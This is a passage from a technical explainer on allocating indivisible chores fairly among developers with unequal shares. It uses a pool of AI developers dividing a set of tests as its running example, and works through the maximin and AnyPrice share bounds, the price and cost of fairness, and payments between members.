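Their worst case has shares of about 0.732 and 0.268. The burdens of its three tests are 73.2, 26.8 and 0 for the larger developer and 36.6, 36.6 and 26.8 for the smaller one, so their WMMS values are 73.2 and 26.8. If the smaller developer does either of the first two tests, it bears at least 36.6, which is 1.366 times its WMMS. If it does neither, the larger developer must do both and bears 100, which is also 1.366 times its WMMS.

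The factor is lower for other shares. Li, Wang and Xing worked out its exact value for every pair of shares. It is 1.25 when the larger developer has 60 per cent, and about 1.11 when it has 90 per cent, because that developer can then do all the testing without far exceeding its WMMS value. The factor is 1 only when the shares are equal. If they differ even slightly, there are costs for which no allocation meets both developers' WMMS values.

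### Larger pools

Giving every test to the largest developer also guarantees a bound for any number of developers, n. That developer bears at most 1/s_max times its WMMS, where s_max is its share. Its share is at least 1/n, so the factor is at most n. Aziz, Chan and Li noted this in 2019, and it remained the best general result for five years.

Wang and colleagues then reduced the factor to the order of log n with a method that uses only shares and rankings. A developer becomes eligible only after bigger developers have taken enough of the large tests. In the running example, B becomes eligible at the third test and C at the tenth, so with six tests C does none. The method splits each test among the eligible developers in proportion to their shares, as if it were divisible, and then a rounding step assigns the whole test to one of them.

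Two teams independently found factors that do not grow with the number of developers. Li, Wang and Xing reached a factor of 12, and Seddighin and Seddighin (2025), in *Improved Weighted Maximin Share Guarantees for Indivisible Chores*, reached 10.8. Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe (October 2026) have since improved on both results. In *Improving the Bounds on Approximating Weighted Maximin Share for Chores*, they proved that a factor of about 4.12 is always achievable and gave an algorithm that finds such an allocation in a reasonable time.

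Li, Wang and Xing had constructed cases with many developers in which no allocation achieves a factor more than negligibly below 2. Nguyen and colleagues also raised this lower bound, finding cases in which the best factor is arbitrarily close to e, about 2.72. Each case has as many tests as developers, and everyone ranks the tests in the same order. Weighted PROPX is trivial to satisfy in these cases by giving each developer one test.

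For small pools, older results are better than the new general one. The table combines the bounds from these papers.

| Number of developers | Factor always achievable | Factor sometimes unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.73 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 3.58 | 1.54 |
| Any number | 4.12 | 2.72 |

The figures for three to five developers come from Seddighin and Seddighin, who combine two approaches. If the shares are nearly equal, developers can ignore the differences and use a method for equal shares. If one share is tiny, they can give that developer nothing and add its share to a larger one. Each approach works badly where the other works well. The factor in the table is for the shares where both do equally badly.

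The same reasoning gives better factors for particular shares. Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A takes over C's obligation. A's load can then grow by a factor of at most 0.7/0.6, and dividing the tests between A and B adds a further factor of at most 1.25. So whatever the tests cost, some allocation gives every developer at most about 1.46 times its WMMS.

### How a constant-factor algorithm works

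Li, Wang and Xing's algorithm is a cautious relative of bid-and-take. It first simplifies the numbers. It rounds every share up to the largest share divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, and rounds costs down in the same way. It adds imaginary tests to fill any gaps, so that each developer's WMMS equals its share of the total, and converts the problem to one in which all developers rank the tests in the same order. Then it assigns the tests:

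1. Take the most costly test that remains.
2. Find the developers for whom this test costs no more than their WMMS, leaving out any that have retired.
3. Give the test to the one with the lowest cost for it. If there is a tie, choose the developer with the smallest share.
4. Retire that developer if its load has reached three times its WMMS.
5. Return to step 1 until no tests remain.

The second step, which bid-and-take lacks, protects small developers from tests that are too large for them. Without the rounding, the steps work out as follows in the running example:

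| Test | Costs to eligible developers | Goes to | That developer's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A 30 | A | 30 |
| t2 | A 25, B 26 | A | 55 |
| t3 | A 20, B 15 | B | 15 |
| t4 | A 12, B 10 | B | 25 |
| t5 | A 8, B 9 | A | 63 |
| t6 | A 5, B 6, C 10 | A | 68 |

C is eligible only for t6, and A can do that test more cheaply. A ends up with about 1.1 times its WMMS, B with less than its own, and C runs no tests.

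The rounding ensures that no developer's load exceeds three times its WMMS. Suppose a developer's WMMS is 8, so that it retires at a load of 24. Each test can add only 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on to its load, and the tests arrive from largest to smallest. The remaining room is therefore always a multiple of what the next test would add, so the load either reaches 24 exactly or stays below it.

Proving that some developer is always eligible is harder, and relies on the fact that there can't be many large tests. Suppose the smallest developer's share is 0.1, and costs are scaled so that each developer's WMMS is 100 times its share. In any developer's best division, a test that costs it more than 10 must be in a bundle meant for someone with a larger share. Those bundles can hold at most 90 in total, so there are at most eight such tests. The smallest developer is eligible for all the others until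 it retires. Li, Wang and Xing then show that the loads assigned so far always total less than three times the combined WMMS of the developers large enough for the next test, so at least one of them still has room.

The algorithm thus achieves a factor of 3 with the simplified numbers. Rounding the shares can double this factor, and rounding the costs can double it again, to 12.

Seddighin and Seddighin avoid the rounding with an algorithm that works through layers of developers, starting with the largest. Within a layer, it groups tests into small bundles and gives each developer a number of bundles that depends on its share. If w is the WMMS of the smallest developer in the layer, each bundle adds at most 3.6w to its recipient's load, and a developer whose WMMS is k times w receives at most 3k bundles. Its load is then at most 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 times its WMMS.

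Nguyen and colleagues also avoid giving a developer tests too large for it, but they divide the rest differently. A developer is eligible for a test if the burden of that test on it is at most about 1.10 times its WMMS. Their algorithm first treats the tests as divisible and splits them among eligible developers so that no developer's total burden exceeds about 3.02 times its WMMS. They prove that such a split always exists.

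To turn the fractions back into whole tests, the algorithm sorts each developer's fractions from most to least burdensome and divides them, in that order, into slots that each hold at most one test's worth. It then matches every test to a slot that contains part of it. Each test in a later slot is no more burdensome to the developer than anything in the slot before it, so only the test in the first slot can add to the developer's load. It adds at most 1.10 times the developer's WMMS, which brings the bound to 3.02 + 1.10, or about 4.12, times the WMMS.

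### What these factors mean for a small developer

A factor of 10.8 would not protect C at all. C's WMMS is 10, so the factor would allow a load of up to 108, but all six tests together are a load of only 100. A factor of 4.12 lowers the limit to about 41. That just rules out the efficient allocation, in which C does t1 and t2 for a load of 42, but C could still be given t1 and t3, a load of 40. This factor cannot restrict any developer whose share is above about 24 per cent.

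The guarantee is much more useful to a very small developer. Suppose C's share were 0.01 and B's 0.39. C's WMMS would then be about 1.03, and its easiest test would cost 10, nearly ten times as much. Any allocation within a factor of 4.12 of each developer's WMMS would therefore give C no tests, while bid-and-take would still give it t1.

The guarantee also adds little when one developer is very large. If A did everything in the running example, it would bear 100, or about 1.6 times its WMMS. When the largest share is above about 24 per cent, giving that developer every test already achieves a factor below 4.12, so the general theorem is needed only for pools with many members and no dominant one.

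Worst-case factors also assume costs chosen to make fairness difficult. The best allocation in the running example is within 2 per cent of WMMS. To test how much the factor depends on the shares, Seddighin and Seddighin drew a billion random sets of shares for each pool size from three to ten. For six developers, their method guaranteed a factor of about 3.05 or better in every set they drew, compared with 3.58 from the earlier theorem. These figures still assume the worst possible costs.

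*Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division* considers goods whose values to each person are drawn independently from the same distribution, with shares that differ by no more than a fixed ratio. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are many people, a weighted proportional allocation very probably exists once there are more than about twice as many goods as people. With only two people, the number of goods has to grow faster than the square root of the ratio between their shares. Tests are chores, not goods, and their burdens on different developers are probably correlated, so these results are only a hint that exact fairness is often possible.

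A pool could search for the allocation of its own tests that comes closest to WMMS, instead of relying on a general factor. Calculating a developer's WMMS is equivalent to scheduling jobs on machines of different speeds so that the last job finishes as early as possible. Large problems are hard to solve exactly, but fast methods come very close. For a few dozen tests, ordinary optimisation software could probably find a good allocation too.

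### The AnyPrice share

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements*, proposed a different standard, the AnyPrice share (APS). For chores, it can be explained as a loan. Each developer owes the pool a debt equal to its obligation share. The tests carry rewards that sum to 1, and a developer repays its debt by doing tests whose rewards add up to at least that amount. It chooses the cheapest such set, but an adversary has set the rewards to make repayment as costly as possible. The APS is what the developer then has to bear. Feige and Huang (2022), in *On picking sequences for chores*, write it as

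APS_i = max over rewards p of (min over sets S with p(S) ≥ s_i of c_i(S)).

The adversary can put the whole reward on the developer's most costly test, which forces the developer to do it. The APS is therefore at least that test's cost, however small the developer's share. It is also at least the proportional limit, because the adversary can make rewards proportional to costs.

In the running example, C's APS is 22, the cost of t1. It can't be higher because the six rewards sum to 1, so at least one test has a reward of 1/6 or more. C can repay its debt of 0.1 by doing that test alone, and no test costs C more than 22. B's APS is 34, also the cost of t1. B can divide the tests into three bundles: t1, t2 with t6, and the other three tests. These bundles cost B 34, 32 and 34. At least one of them must carry a third or more of the rewards, which is enough to repay B's debt of 0.3, so B's APS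 can't be higher than 34.

A's APS is 63. If the rewards for t1 to t6 are 30, 25, 20, 12, 12 and 5, which total 104, no bundle costing A 62 or less earns 60 per cent of the total. Five bundles show that 63 is enough for any rewards: t1, t2 and t5; t1, t3, t5 and t6; t1, t4, t5 and t6; and t2, t3, t4 and t6 counted twice. None costs A more than 63. Each test appears in at least three of the five, so the bundles earn at least 60 per cent of the rewards on average, and at least one of them must earn that much.

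The allocation closest to WMMS, with costs of 63, 25 and 10, therefore meets every developer's APS. So does the bid-and-take allocation, in which C does the largest test.

Any weighted PROP1 allocation, including the one from bid-and-take, keeps every developer within twice its APS, because each developer bears at most its proportional limit plus the cost of one test, and neither exceeds its APS. Feige and Huang lowered the factor to 1.733 with a picking order that depends only on the shares. When shares are equal, their method achieves 1.6, and they prove that no picking order can guarantee a factor below 1.5 in large pools.

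Their analysis uses a simpler lower bound on the APS, the "chore share", which is the largest of three amounts. The first two are the proportional limit and the cost of the developer's largest test. The third is the combined cost of the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest tests, where k is 1/s_i rounded down. If the k + 1 largest tests carry equal rewards and the rest carry none, one test is not enough to repay the debt, so the developer has to do two, and these are the lowest-cost pair. The chore shares in the running example are 60 for A, 34 for B and 22 for C.

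### Choosing between WMMS and the AnyPrice share

Babaioff and colleagues prefer the APS because it depends only on a developer's own costs and share, while the WMMS also depends on how the other developers split the remaining share. In their example with goods, one person has a 99 per cent claim to 100 identical items. If 100 other people split the remaining 1 per cent claim, the first person's WMMS is zero, because any division of 100 items among 101 people leaves someone with nothing.

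A developer's share of the testing can also depend on how the rest of the pool is divided into firms. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and there are two tests that would cost any developer 50 each. Each developer has a WMMS of 50, so each does one test. If the second developer then splits into 50 firms with shares of 0.01 each, the first developer's WMMS rises to 100, and each small firm's is 2. Any allocation that keeps every developer's cost within 4.12 times its WMMS now makes the first developer do both tests, although its own share has not changed. Counting affiliated companies as one developer would prevent deliberate splitting, but the same problem could arise in a pool that already has one large member and many small, unaffiliated ones.

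The first developer's APS remains 50 after the split, so one of the small firms has to do the other test and bears 50 times its proportional limit. Under WMMS, the first developer bears twice its own limit. If the aim is to prevent extreme burdens, WMMS is better here, though a developer that accepted a 50 per cent share and ended up doing everything would still have a reasonable complaint.

Babaioff and colleagues also object to WMMS because, in some cases with goods, every allocation leaves someone with at most 1/n of its WMMS. The objection matters little for tests, because the factor of 4.12 holds for any number of developers.

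A more practical advantage of the APS is that developers can achieve the factor of 1.733 by taking turns, without revealing their costs. The algorithms that keep loads within a constant factor of WMMS need those costs. Wang and colleagues' method needs only rankings, but its factor grows with the number of developers. Li, Wang and Xing leave open whether a method based on rankings could do better.

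For developers of similar size, the APS is probably adequate and is easier to achieve. If the pool includes very small firms, WMMS is the better standard, because the APS always allows a firm to be assigned the test that is largest for it. If members won't disclose their costs, they can still protect the smallest firms by letting them start picking only after the largest tests have been taken, as Wang and colleagues do.

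## How much extra total cost fairness adds

The assignment with the lowest total cost gives t1 and t2 to C, the smallest developer in the running example. Weighted PROPX and weighted EF1 both rule this out, so another developer has to do at least one of those tests at a higher cost. The increase in the total depends on the fairness standard, the developers' shares and how much their suitability for the tests differs.

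### The price of fairness

For one particular set of developers and tests, the increase can be expressed as a ratio: the total cost of the cheapest fair allocation divided by the total cost of the efficient one. A ratio of 1 means that fairness adds nothing, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the total. The price of fairness is the worst such ratio over all possible cases:

price of fairness = max over cases of (lowest total cost of a fair allocation / total cost of the efficient allocation).

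*A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) credits the idea of measuring how much fairness adds to total cost to Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, who published it in 2009. The measure resembles the "price of anarchy" in game theory, which is how much worse things get when everyone acts selfishly. Caragiannis and colleagues studied exact standards such as proportionality, and left out cases in which no allocation meets them. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikos Trichakis extended the analysis to other ideas of fairness in 2011. Later researchers turned to standards such as EF1, which at least one allocation always meets.

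The ratio can exceed 1 only if developers differ in what they are good at. If A, B and C all had A's costs, the six tests would cost 100 in total however the developers divided them, so any fair allocation would also be efficient.

If A, B and C could split every test in proportion to their shares, their total cost would also be 100, so 100 is a useful benchmark even when costs differ. The efficient allocation costs 80, so specialisation saves 20 points, where a point is 1 per cent of what it would cost a developer to run all the tests. The price of fairness reflects how much of that saving the developers have to give up.

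### What fairness costs in the running example

Bid-and-take finds the cheapest weighted PROPX allocation, which costs 85, about 1.06 times the efficient total. This is the minimum because weighted PROPX allows C at most one test. If C did none, A and B would need at least 93 to do all six. Giving C t1 lowers that total by 8 and giving it t2 lowers it by 5, while C would do any of the other four at a higher cost than A or B.

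The same allocation also has the lowest total cost possible under each of weighted PROP1, weighted EF1 and the AnyPrice share. Any total below 85 would require C to do both t1 and t2, which all of these standards forbid.

Protecting C from large tests raises the total cost. Seddighin and Seddighin call an allocation α-WMMS if no developer bears more than α times its weighted maximin share. The table shows the lowest possible total cost for decreasing values of α.

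| A does | B does | C does | Total cost | Ratio to efficient total | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1, t2 | 80 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| t2, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1 | 85 | 1.06 | 2.20 |
| t1, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t2 | 88 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| t1, t2, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | nothing | 93 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4, t6 | nothing | 94 | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4 | t6 | 98 | 1.23 | 1.02 |

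Relieving C of both large tests adds 13 points to the total. The last step, from 94 to 98, brings the allocation as close to WMMS as possible, but few pools would think it worth the extra 4 points, because it gives C a test to reduce B's load from 31 to 25.

The price of fairness counts only the fair allocation with the lowest total cost, and a pool may end up with a higher one. In the running example, the picking sequence for weighted EF1 gives a total cost of 100, although another weighted EF1 allocation has a total of 85. With the softer version, x = 1/2, the total is 107. Because picking sequences use only rankings, they can lose all the savings from specialisation.

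Bid-and-take uses the actual costs but does not always find the allocation with the lowest total cost. In the earlier two-developer example where it produced waste, its allocation costs 98, while the improved one costs 79. The lowest possible total is 78, so fairness need add only 1 in that case.

### The worst cases for weighted PROPX

Li and colleagues show that when shares are equal, the price of PROPX grows in proportion to the number of developers, n. It is never more than n, and in some cases it is at least n/6.

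Suppose there are 100 developers and 100 tests. One developer, a specialist, can do 99 of the tests for 0.02 points each but would need 98.02 points for the last. Each of the other developers needs 1 point per test. In the efficient allocation, the specialist does its 99 tests and someone else does the last, for a total of 2.98 points. But the specialist's limit is 1 point, so under PROPX it can do at most 51 tests. The others have to do the remaining 49 at 1 point each, which raises the total to 50.02, nearly 17 times the efficient figure.

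With ten developers, the same construction gives a ratio of only 1.86, so the result is less worrying for a pool of six companies than for a pool of a hundred.

Fairness can raise the total cost by a much larger factor when developers have unequal shares. If all developers rank the tests in the same order, the worst-case factor grows with the number of tests. In Li and colleagues' worst cases, a very small developer is good at the two tests that a very large one finds hardest. With 20 tests, the large developer's cost would be 50 for each of those two and zero for the rest, while the small developer's cost would be 5 for any test. The lowest possible total is 10, with the small developer doing both hard tests. Weighted PROPX allows the small developer only one test because its share is so low, so the large developer has to do one of the hard tests and the total rises to 55.

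The ratio cannot exceed m in such cases. All developers agree on which test is most costly, and it costs each of them at least the average, 100/m. The efficient total is therefore at least 100/m, and bid-and-take always finds an allocation with a total cost of at most 100.

If developers rank the tests differently, there is no limit at all. Li and colleagues prove this with two developers and three tests, using a small number ε that can be as close to zero as one likes. With ε = 0.01 and costs scaled to total 1, the case is:

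| Developer | Share | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Small | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

In the efficient allocation, the small developer does the first two tests and the large one does the third, for a total of 0.02. Weighted PROPX allows the small developer only one test, because with any two it would still exceed its limit of 0.0001 after the smaller was removed. The large developer must therefore do the first or second test, so the total is at least 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51, which is 25.5 times the efficient total. With ε = 0.001 and the small developer's share reduced to match, the ratio is about 250.

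Weighted PROPX reduces the small developer's load only from 200 times its limit to 100 times, while raising the large developer's load from nothing to half of all the work. It can therefore greatly increase total cost without giving a small firm much protection.

### A limit that depends on the smallest share

The ratio can grow without limit in these cases because the small developer's share shrinks along with ε. For any fixed set of shares, the lemmas Li and colleagues use for equal shares imply an upper limit. We write s_min for the smallest share and scale each developer's costs to total 1.

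1. Some weighted PROPX allocation always has a total cost of at most 1. In bid-and-take, doing all the tests would cost the developer that stays active to the end at least as much as the actual total, and it would cost that developer exactly 1. The same limit holds when rankings differ, because the conversion to real tests never raises anyone's load.
2. Suppose the efficient allocation costs s_min or less. No developer can bear more than the whole total, so each bears at most s_min, which is within its own limit. The efficient allocation is then already fair, and the ratio is 1.
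3. Otherwise the efficient allocation costs more than s_min. A fair allocation costs at most 1, so the ratio is below 1/s_min.

If every member of a pool has a share of at least 5 per cent, weighted PROPX can therefore never multiply the total cost by more than 20. In the running example, the smallest share is 0.1, so the limit is 10. A pool that knows its members' costs can calculate a tighter limit by dividing 1 by the efficient total. In the example, this limit is 1/0.80 = 1.25, and the actual ratio is 1.06.

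With a 5 per cent floor, the worst-case fair total is between about 10 and 20 times the efficient total. Suppose two developers have shares of 0.95 and 0.05. Three tests cost the larger one 50, 50 and 0, and the smaller one 5.1, 0.1 and 94.8. The efficient allocation gives the first two tests to the smaller developer and the third to the larger, for a total of 5.2. This is unfair because removing the 0.1 test would still leave the smaller developer with 5.1, above its limit of 5. The larger developer therefore has to take one of the first two tests, and the lowest fair total is 50.1, or 9.6 times the efficient total.

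In this case, a tolerance of a fifth of a point would have saved almost 45 points. A pool could reasonably let a developer exceed its limit slightly when enforcing it strictly would add this much to the total, provided the developer agrees.

A floor on shares can also be a bad way to save money. If the pool in the table above met a 5 per cent floor by excluding the small developer, the large one would have to do all the testing. The ratio would be 1, because only one allocation would be possible, but the total cost would be 1 instead of 0.51. Raising the small developer's share to 5 per cent would keep its expertise in the pool. The efficient allocation would then be fair, because the small developer's load of 0.02 would be within its new limit, but it would have to accept an obligation 500 times as large.

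### Standards that compare developers with one another

The limit of 1/s_min doesn't apply to EF1, even when all developers have equal shares. An example adapted from a construction by Li, Sun and Xing has three such developers and eleven tests. One developer is a specialist that can do ten of the tests for 0.1 points each but would need 99 points for the eleventh. The other two would each need 10 points for each of the ten tests and none for the eleventh.

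In the efficient allocation, the specialist does the ten tests, one of the others does the eleventh, and the third developer does nothing. The total cost is 1. Each developer's cost is well below the limit of 33.3, so the allocation is proportional. However, it isn't EF1, because the specialist would still have nine tests after leaving one out, while another developer has none. Under EF1, the specialist can do at most four of the ten and the others do three each, which raises the total cost to 60.4. If the specialist's ten tests cost 0.01 each instead, the EF1 total is about 600 times the efficient total, and this ratio grows without limit as their cost approaches zero.

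Most people would probably accept the efficient allocation here, since the work is trivial for the specialist. But EF1 requires moving six of the specialist's tests to two other developers, who do them at a hundred times the cost.

The EF1 allocation is also Pareto optimal. If the specialist took back one test, another developer would save 10 points, but the specialist's cost would rise by 0.1 points. Mahara's theorem guarantees that a weighted EF1 and Pareto optimal allocation exists, but as this example shows, that does not limit the total cost.

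With only two developers, the price of EF1 is much lower. One developer's tests are then everything that the other doesn't do, so comparing the two loads is the same as comparing each load with a proportional limit. Wu and colleagues prove that the price of weighted EF1 for two developers is exactly

1 + α/4,

where α is now the larger share divided by the smaller. It is 1.25 for equal shares, 1.75 for shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and 3.25 for shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

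Their worst case again involves a small developer that is good at the tests the large one finds hard. Suppose the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and three tests cost the larger developer 0, 50 and 50, and the smaller one 58, 21 and 21. The efficient allocation gives the last two tests to the smaller developer, for a total cost of 42. Even if one of those tests is left out, the smaller developer bears 21, or 84 per unit of its obligation. The larger developer's test would cost the smaller one 58, which is only about 77 per unit of the larger developer's obligation. One of the smaller developer's tests therefore has to move to the larger developer, which raises the total to 71.

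To find a fair allocation at a reasonable cost, Wu and colleagues line up the tests by comparative advantage, from those that best suit the first developer to those that best suit the second. The efficient allocation divides this line where the two developers' costs are equal. If that gives one developer too much, the dividing point moves into that developer's part of the line, so the first tests reassigned are those at which the other developer is least disadvantaged.

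*Fairness Criteria for Allocating Indivisible Chores* (Sun, Chen and Doan, 2021) calculates how much several fairness standards for equal shares add to total cost. They include the maximin share, which is the equal-share version of WMMS, and the pairwise maximin share, which applies the same idea to each pair of developers and the tests they hold between them. Some of these standards cannot always be met, so the figures cover only cases where a fair allocation exists. The table combines these figures with Li and colleagues' results on PROPX and Wu and colleagues' results on weighted EF1.

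| Standard | Shares | Price with two developers | Price with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF1 | equal | 1.25 | no limit |
| EFX | equal | 2 | no limit |
| Pairwise maximin share | equal | 2 | no limit |
| Maximin share | equal | 2 | between n/2 and n² |
| Twice the maximin share | equal | 1 | between (n + 3)/6 and n |
| PROPX | equal | at most 2 | between n/6 and n |
| Weighted EF1 | unequal | 1 + α/4 | no limit |
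| Weighted PROPX, same ranking of tests | unequal | between m/4 and m | between m/4 and m |
| Weighted PROPX, any rankings | unequal | no limit, but below 1/s_min for given shares | no limit, but below 1/s_min for given shares |

Allowing developers to exceed their maximin shares reduces the price of fairness considerably. For two developers with equal shares, the price is 2 if neither may exceed its maximin share. Sun and colleagues show that it falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, if each may bear up to one and a half times that amount. At twice the maximin share it falls to 1, because every allocation then qualifies.

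One of their examples shows why the strict standard can add so much to the total cost. Suppose three tests cost one developer 50, 49 and 1, and the other 50, 1 and 49. The second developer can do the first two tests for 51, and the first can do the third for 1, for a total of 52. But the strict standard caps each developer's cost at its maximin share, which is 50 for both. Whoever does the first test can therefore do nothing else, and the other must do both remaining tests for 50. Lowering the maximum load from 51 to 50 thus raises the total from 52 to 100.

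The price can also be higher when tests overlap, so that a developer saves money by doing them together. For two developers with equal shares and overlapping tests, Sun and colleagues put the price of EF1 between 2 and 4 and the price of the maximin share at 3. A company whose main expense is setting up a laboratory might pay 99 for either of two biology tests but only 100 for both. If a fair division gives it even one of them, it has to pay for the whole laboratory.

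### Measuring the difference instead of the ratio

Li, Sun and Xing argue that the ratio is a poor guide for chores, because almost any increase looks enormous when the efficient total is close to zero. They propose the cost of fairness, which is the worst-case difference between the lowest fair total and the efficient total. When each developer's costs are scaled to total 1, the cost of EF1 for n developers is between 1 − 1/n and 1, while its price (the ratio) has no upper limit for three or more developers.

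In their proof, developers take turns picking tests. With three developers, the procedure is run three times from the start, repeating the order A, B, C in the first run, B, C, A in the second and C, A, B in the third, so each developer goes first, second and third once. Three tests are picked in each full round, so a developer that goes first bears at most its lowest, fourth-lowest, seventh-lowest cost and so on. If it goes second, it bears at most its second-lowest, fifth-lowest and so on, and if it goes third, at most its third-lowest, sixth-lowest and so on. Over the three runs, these amounts include each of its costs exactly once, so they sum to its total cost of 1.

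The three developers together therefore bear at most 3 over the three orders, so at least one order has a total of 1 or less. That order produces an EF1 allocation, as every order does. If A, B and C had equal shares in the running example, the three totals would be 98, 97 and 105 points, which average 100.

The difference also distinguishes between standards that have the same ratio. Equitability compares developers' loads, each measured by that developer's own costs. EQ1 requires the loads to be equal after removing one test, and EQX after removing any test, just as EF1 and EFX do for envy. The ratio is infinite for both, but the difference is at most 1 for EQ1 and at most n for EQX, where n is as bad as having every developer bear the cost of all the tests.

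A case with two developers, adapted from their proof, shows how EQX can raise the total cost so much. Three tests cost the first developer 97, 1 and 2, and the second 1, 97 and 2. If each does the test that costs it 1, and either also does the third, the total is 4. One developer then bears 3 and the other 1. EQ1 accepts this allocation because removing the larger test from the first load leaves 1, which equals the other load. EQX rejects it because removing the smaller test leaves 2. The only EQX allocations make both developers do the test that costs them 97, for a total of 196.

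The first step of the derivation above shows that some weighted PROPX allocation always has a total cost of at most 1. Fairness therefore never adds more than 1 to the total, however unequal the shares are. In the case with ε = 0.01, where the ratio was 25.5, it adds 0.49.

The ratio of the fair total to the efficient total can rank two cases in the opposite order from the difference between them. Suppose the large developer's share is 0.99, the small one's is 0.01, and there are 101 tests. A hundred of them cost the large developer 1 point each and the small one 0.1, while the last costs the large developer nothing and the small one 90. The efficient total is 10. Under weighted PROPX, the small developer can do only eleven of the hundred tests, so the total rises to 90.1. The ratio is about 9, much lower than the other case's 25.5, but the difference is about 80 points, compared with 49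 in the other case.

A pool planning its budget should probably pay more attention to the difference, since a large multiple of a trivial sum may still be affordable. The ratio is more useful for judging how much of the available savings a fair division gives up. A difference of up to 1 isn't necessarily small, because it can equal one developer's burden from running every test.

Finding the EF1 allocation with the lowest total cost can be hard in large pools. Li, Sun and Xing prove that, with three developers, no fast algorithm can always find an EF1 allocation whose total is less than 25 points above the lowest possible, unless a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard can be solved quickly. With two developers, a fast algorithm can get as close to the lowest total as desired.

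### What normalised costs leave out

All these results use normalised costs, which don't show how much money each developer would need. Suppose doing all six tests in the running example would cost A $20 million, B $30 million and C $60 million, perhaps because C has few staff and would have to hire contractors. A point is then worth $200,000 for A, $300,000 for B and $600,000 for C.

| A does | B does | C does | Total in points | Total in dollars |
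|---|---|---|---|---|
| t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1, t2 | 80 | $35.3 million |
| t2, t5, t6 | t3, t4 | t1 | 85 | $28.3 million |
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4, t6 | nothing | 94 | $21.9 million |
| t1, t2, t5 | t3, t4 | t6 | 98 | $26.1 million |
| all six | nothing | nothing | 100 | $20.0 million |

The efficient allocation has the lowest total in points but costs the most of the five in dollars. In points, C seems well suited to t1 because t1 is a small part of C's total burden, but the test would cost C $13.2 million and A only $6 million. Moving from the efficient allocation to the bid-and-take allocation adds 5 points to the total but saves the industry $7 million.

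Fairness still raises the dollar cost, because the cheapest plan gives everything to A. The cheapest weighted PROPX allocation in dollars, shown in the third row of the table, costs 1.1 times the minimum.

Without normalisation, however, the price of fairness has no limit, even when shares are equal and everyone ranks the tests in the same order. Li and colleagues point out that the efficient allocation may then give every test to one developer, which a fair allocation cannot do. Suppose two developers have equal shares, and four identical tests cost one of them $1 million each and the other $100 million each. The first could do all four for $4 million. Under PROPX it can do only three, so the other must do the fourth and the total rises to $103 million. After normalisation, every test costs both developers 25 points, so fairness appears to add nothing to the total.

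A version of the smallest-share limit still holds if developers' total costs are not too far apart. Let r be the highest cost any developer would face for doing all the tests, divided by the lowest. A weighted PROPX allocation with a normalised total of at most 1 costs no more dollars than the most expensive developer would need to do every test. If the cheapest allocation in dollars costs no more than s_min times what the least expensive developer would need, it is already proportional, so fairness adds no cost. Fairness therefore multiplies the lowest possible dollar cost by at most r/s_min. With r = 3 and a 5 per cent floor on shares, the limit is 60 instead of 20.

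Normalisation can also make the price of fairness depend on a test that hardly matters. In the case with ε = 0.01, the small developer's cost for each of the first two tests is only 0.01 because the third would cost it 0.98. The large developer can do the third test at no cost. If the pool removes that test and rescales the costs, each remaining test costs either developer 0.5. Every allocation then has a total cost of 1, and the price of fairness falls from 25.5 to 1, although neither developer's ability to do the remaining tests has changed.

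There are still good reasons to normalise. Some burdens, such as taking scarce experts away from other work, are hard to express in dollars. Without normalisation, a developer could also make itself look expensive for every test by doubling all its figures. The same expense can also be a much greater sacrifice for a small company than for a large one. Normalisation corrects for this, but only by assuming that doing all the tests would be an equal sacrifice for everyone.

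The developers don't have to choose between the two scales, because rescaling the costs doesn't change which allocations satisfy weighted PROPX or weighted EF1. They could use either standard to decide which allocations are fair, then choose the fair allocation that costs the fewest dollars.

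## Payments between developers and truthful cost reports

In the running example, fairness raises the total cost because it stops C from doing both t1 and t2. If developers can pay one another, C can do both tests and A can compensate C. The total cost then stays at its minimum, and only each developer's burden after payments has to match its share.

### Splitting the lowest bill by share

Suppose a point of cost is worth the same sum of money, say $100,000, to A, B and C. They use the efficient allocation, which costs 80 points or $8 million, and split that bill by obligation share. If T is the lowest possible total, developer i receives

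r_i = c_i(X_i) − s_i × T,

and a negative figure means that it pays.

| Developer | Tests | Cost of its tests | Its part of the bill | Payment | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | t5, t6 | 13 | 48 | pays 35 | 60 |
| B | t3, t4 | 25 | 24 | receives 1 | 30 |
| C | t1, t2 | 42 | 8 | receives 34 | 10 |

After the payments, A bears 48, B 24 and C 8. All three are well within their limits, which no allocation of whole tests can achieve without payments. The payments keep developers within their limits for any costs and shares, because T is never more than c_i(M), the cost of having developer i run every test.

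No developer envies another, either. If C took over A's tests and payment, it would bear 24 + 35 = 59, or about 98 per unit of A's obligation, whereas its current burden is 80 per unit of its own. The same is true of every pair, because each test is already assigned to the developer that does it most cheaply.

### What the split assumes

The split needs costs on a common scale, which normalised points don't provide. In the dollar version of the example, A would do everything at a cost of $20 million, and B and C would pay it $6 million and $2 million. A would then bear $12 million, which is its limit, so it would gain nothing. B and C would pay $3 million and $4 million less than their limits of $9 million and $6 million.

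Even with a common scale, the developers may disagree about who deserves the savings. In the points version, A and B would need 93 points to do all the tests without C, so C's skill saves 13 points. Yet C ends up only 2 points below its limit, while A ends up 12 below. A specialist in C's position would probably want to make a profit as well as cover its costs.

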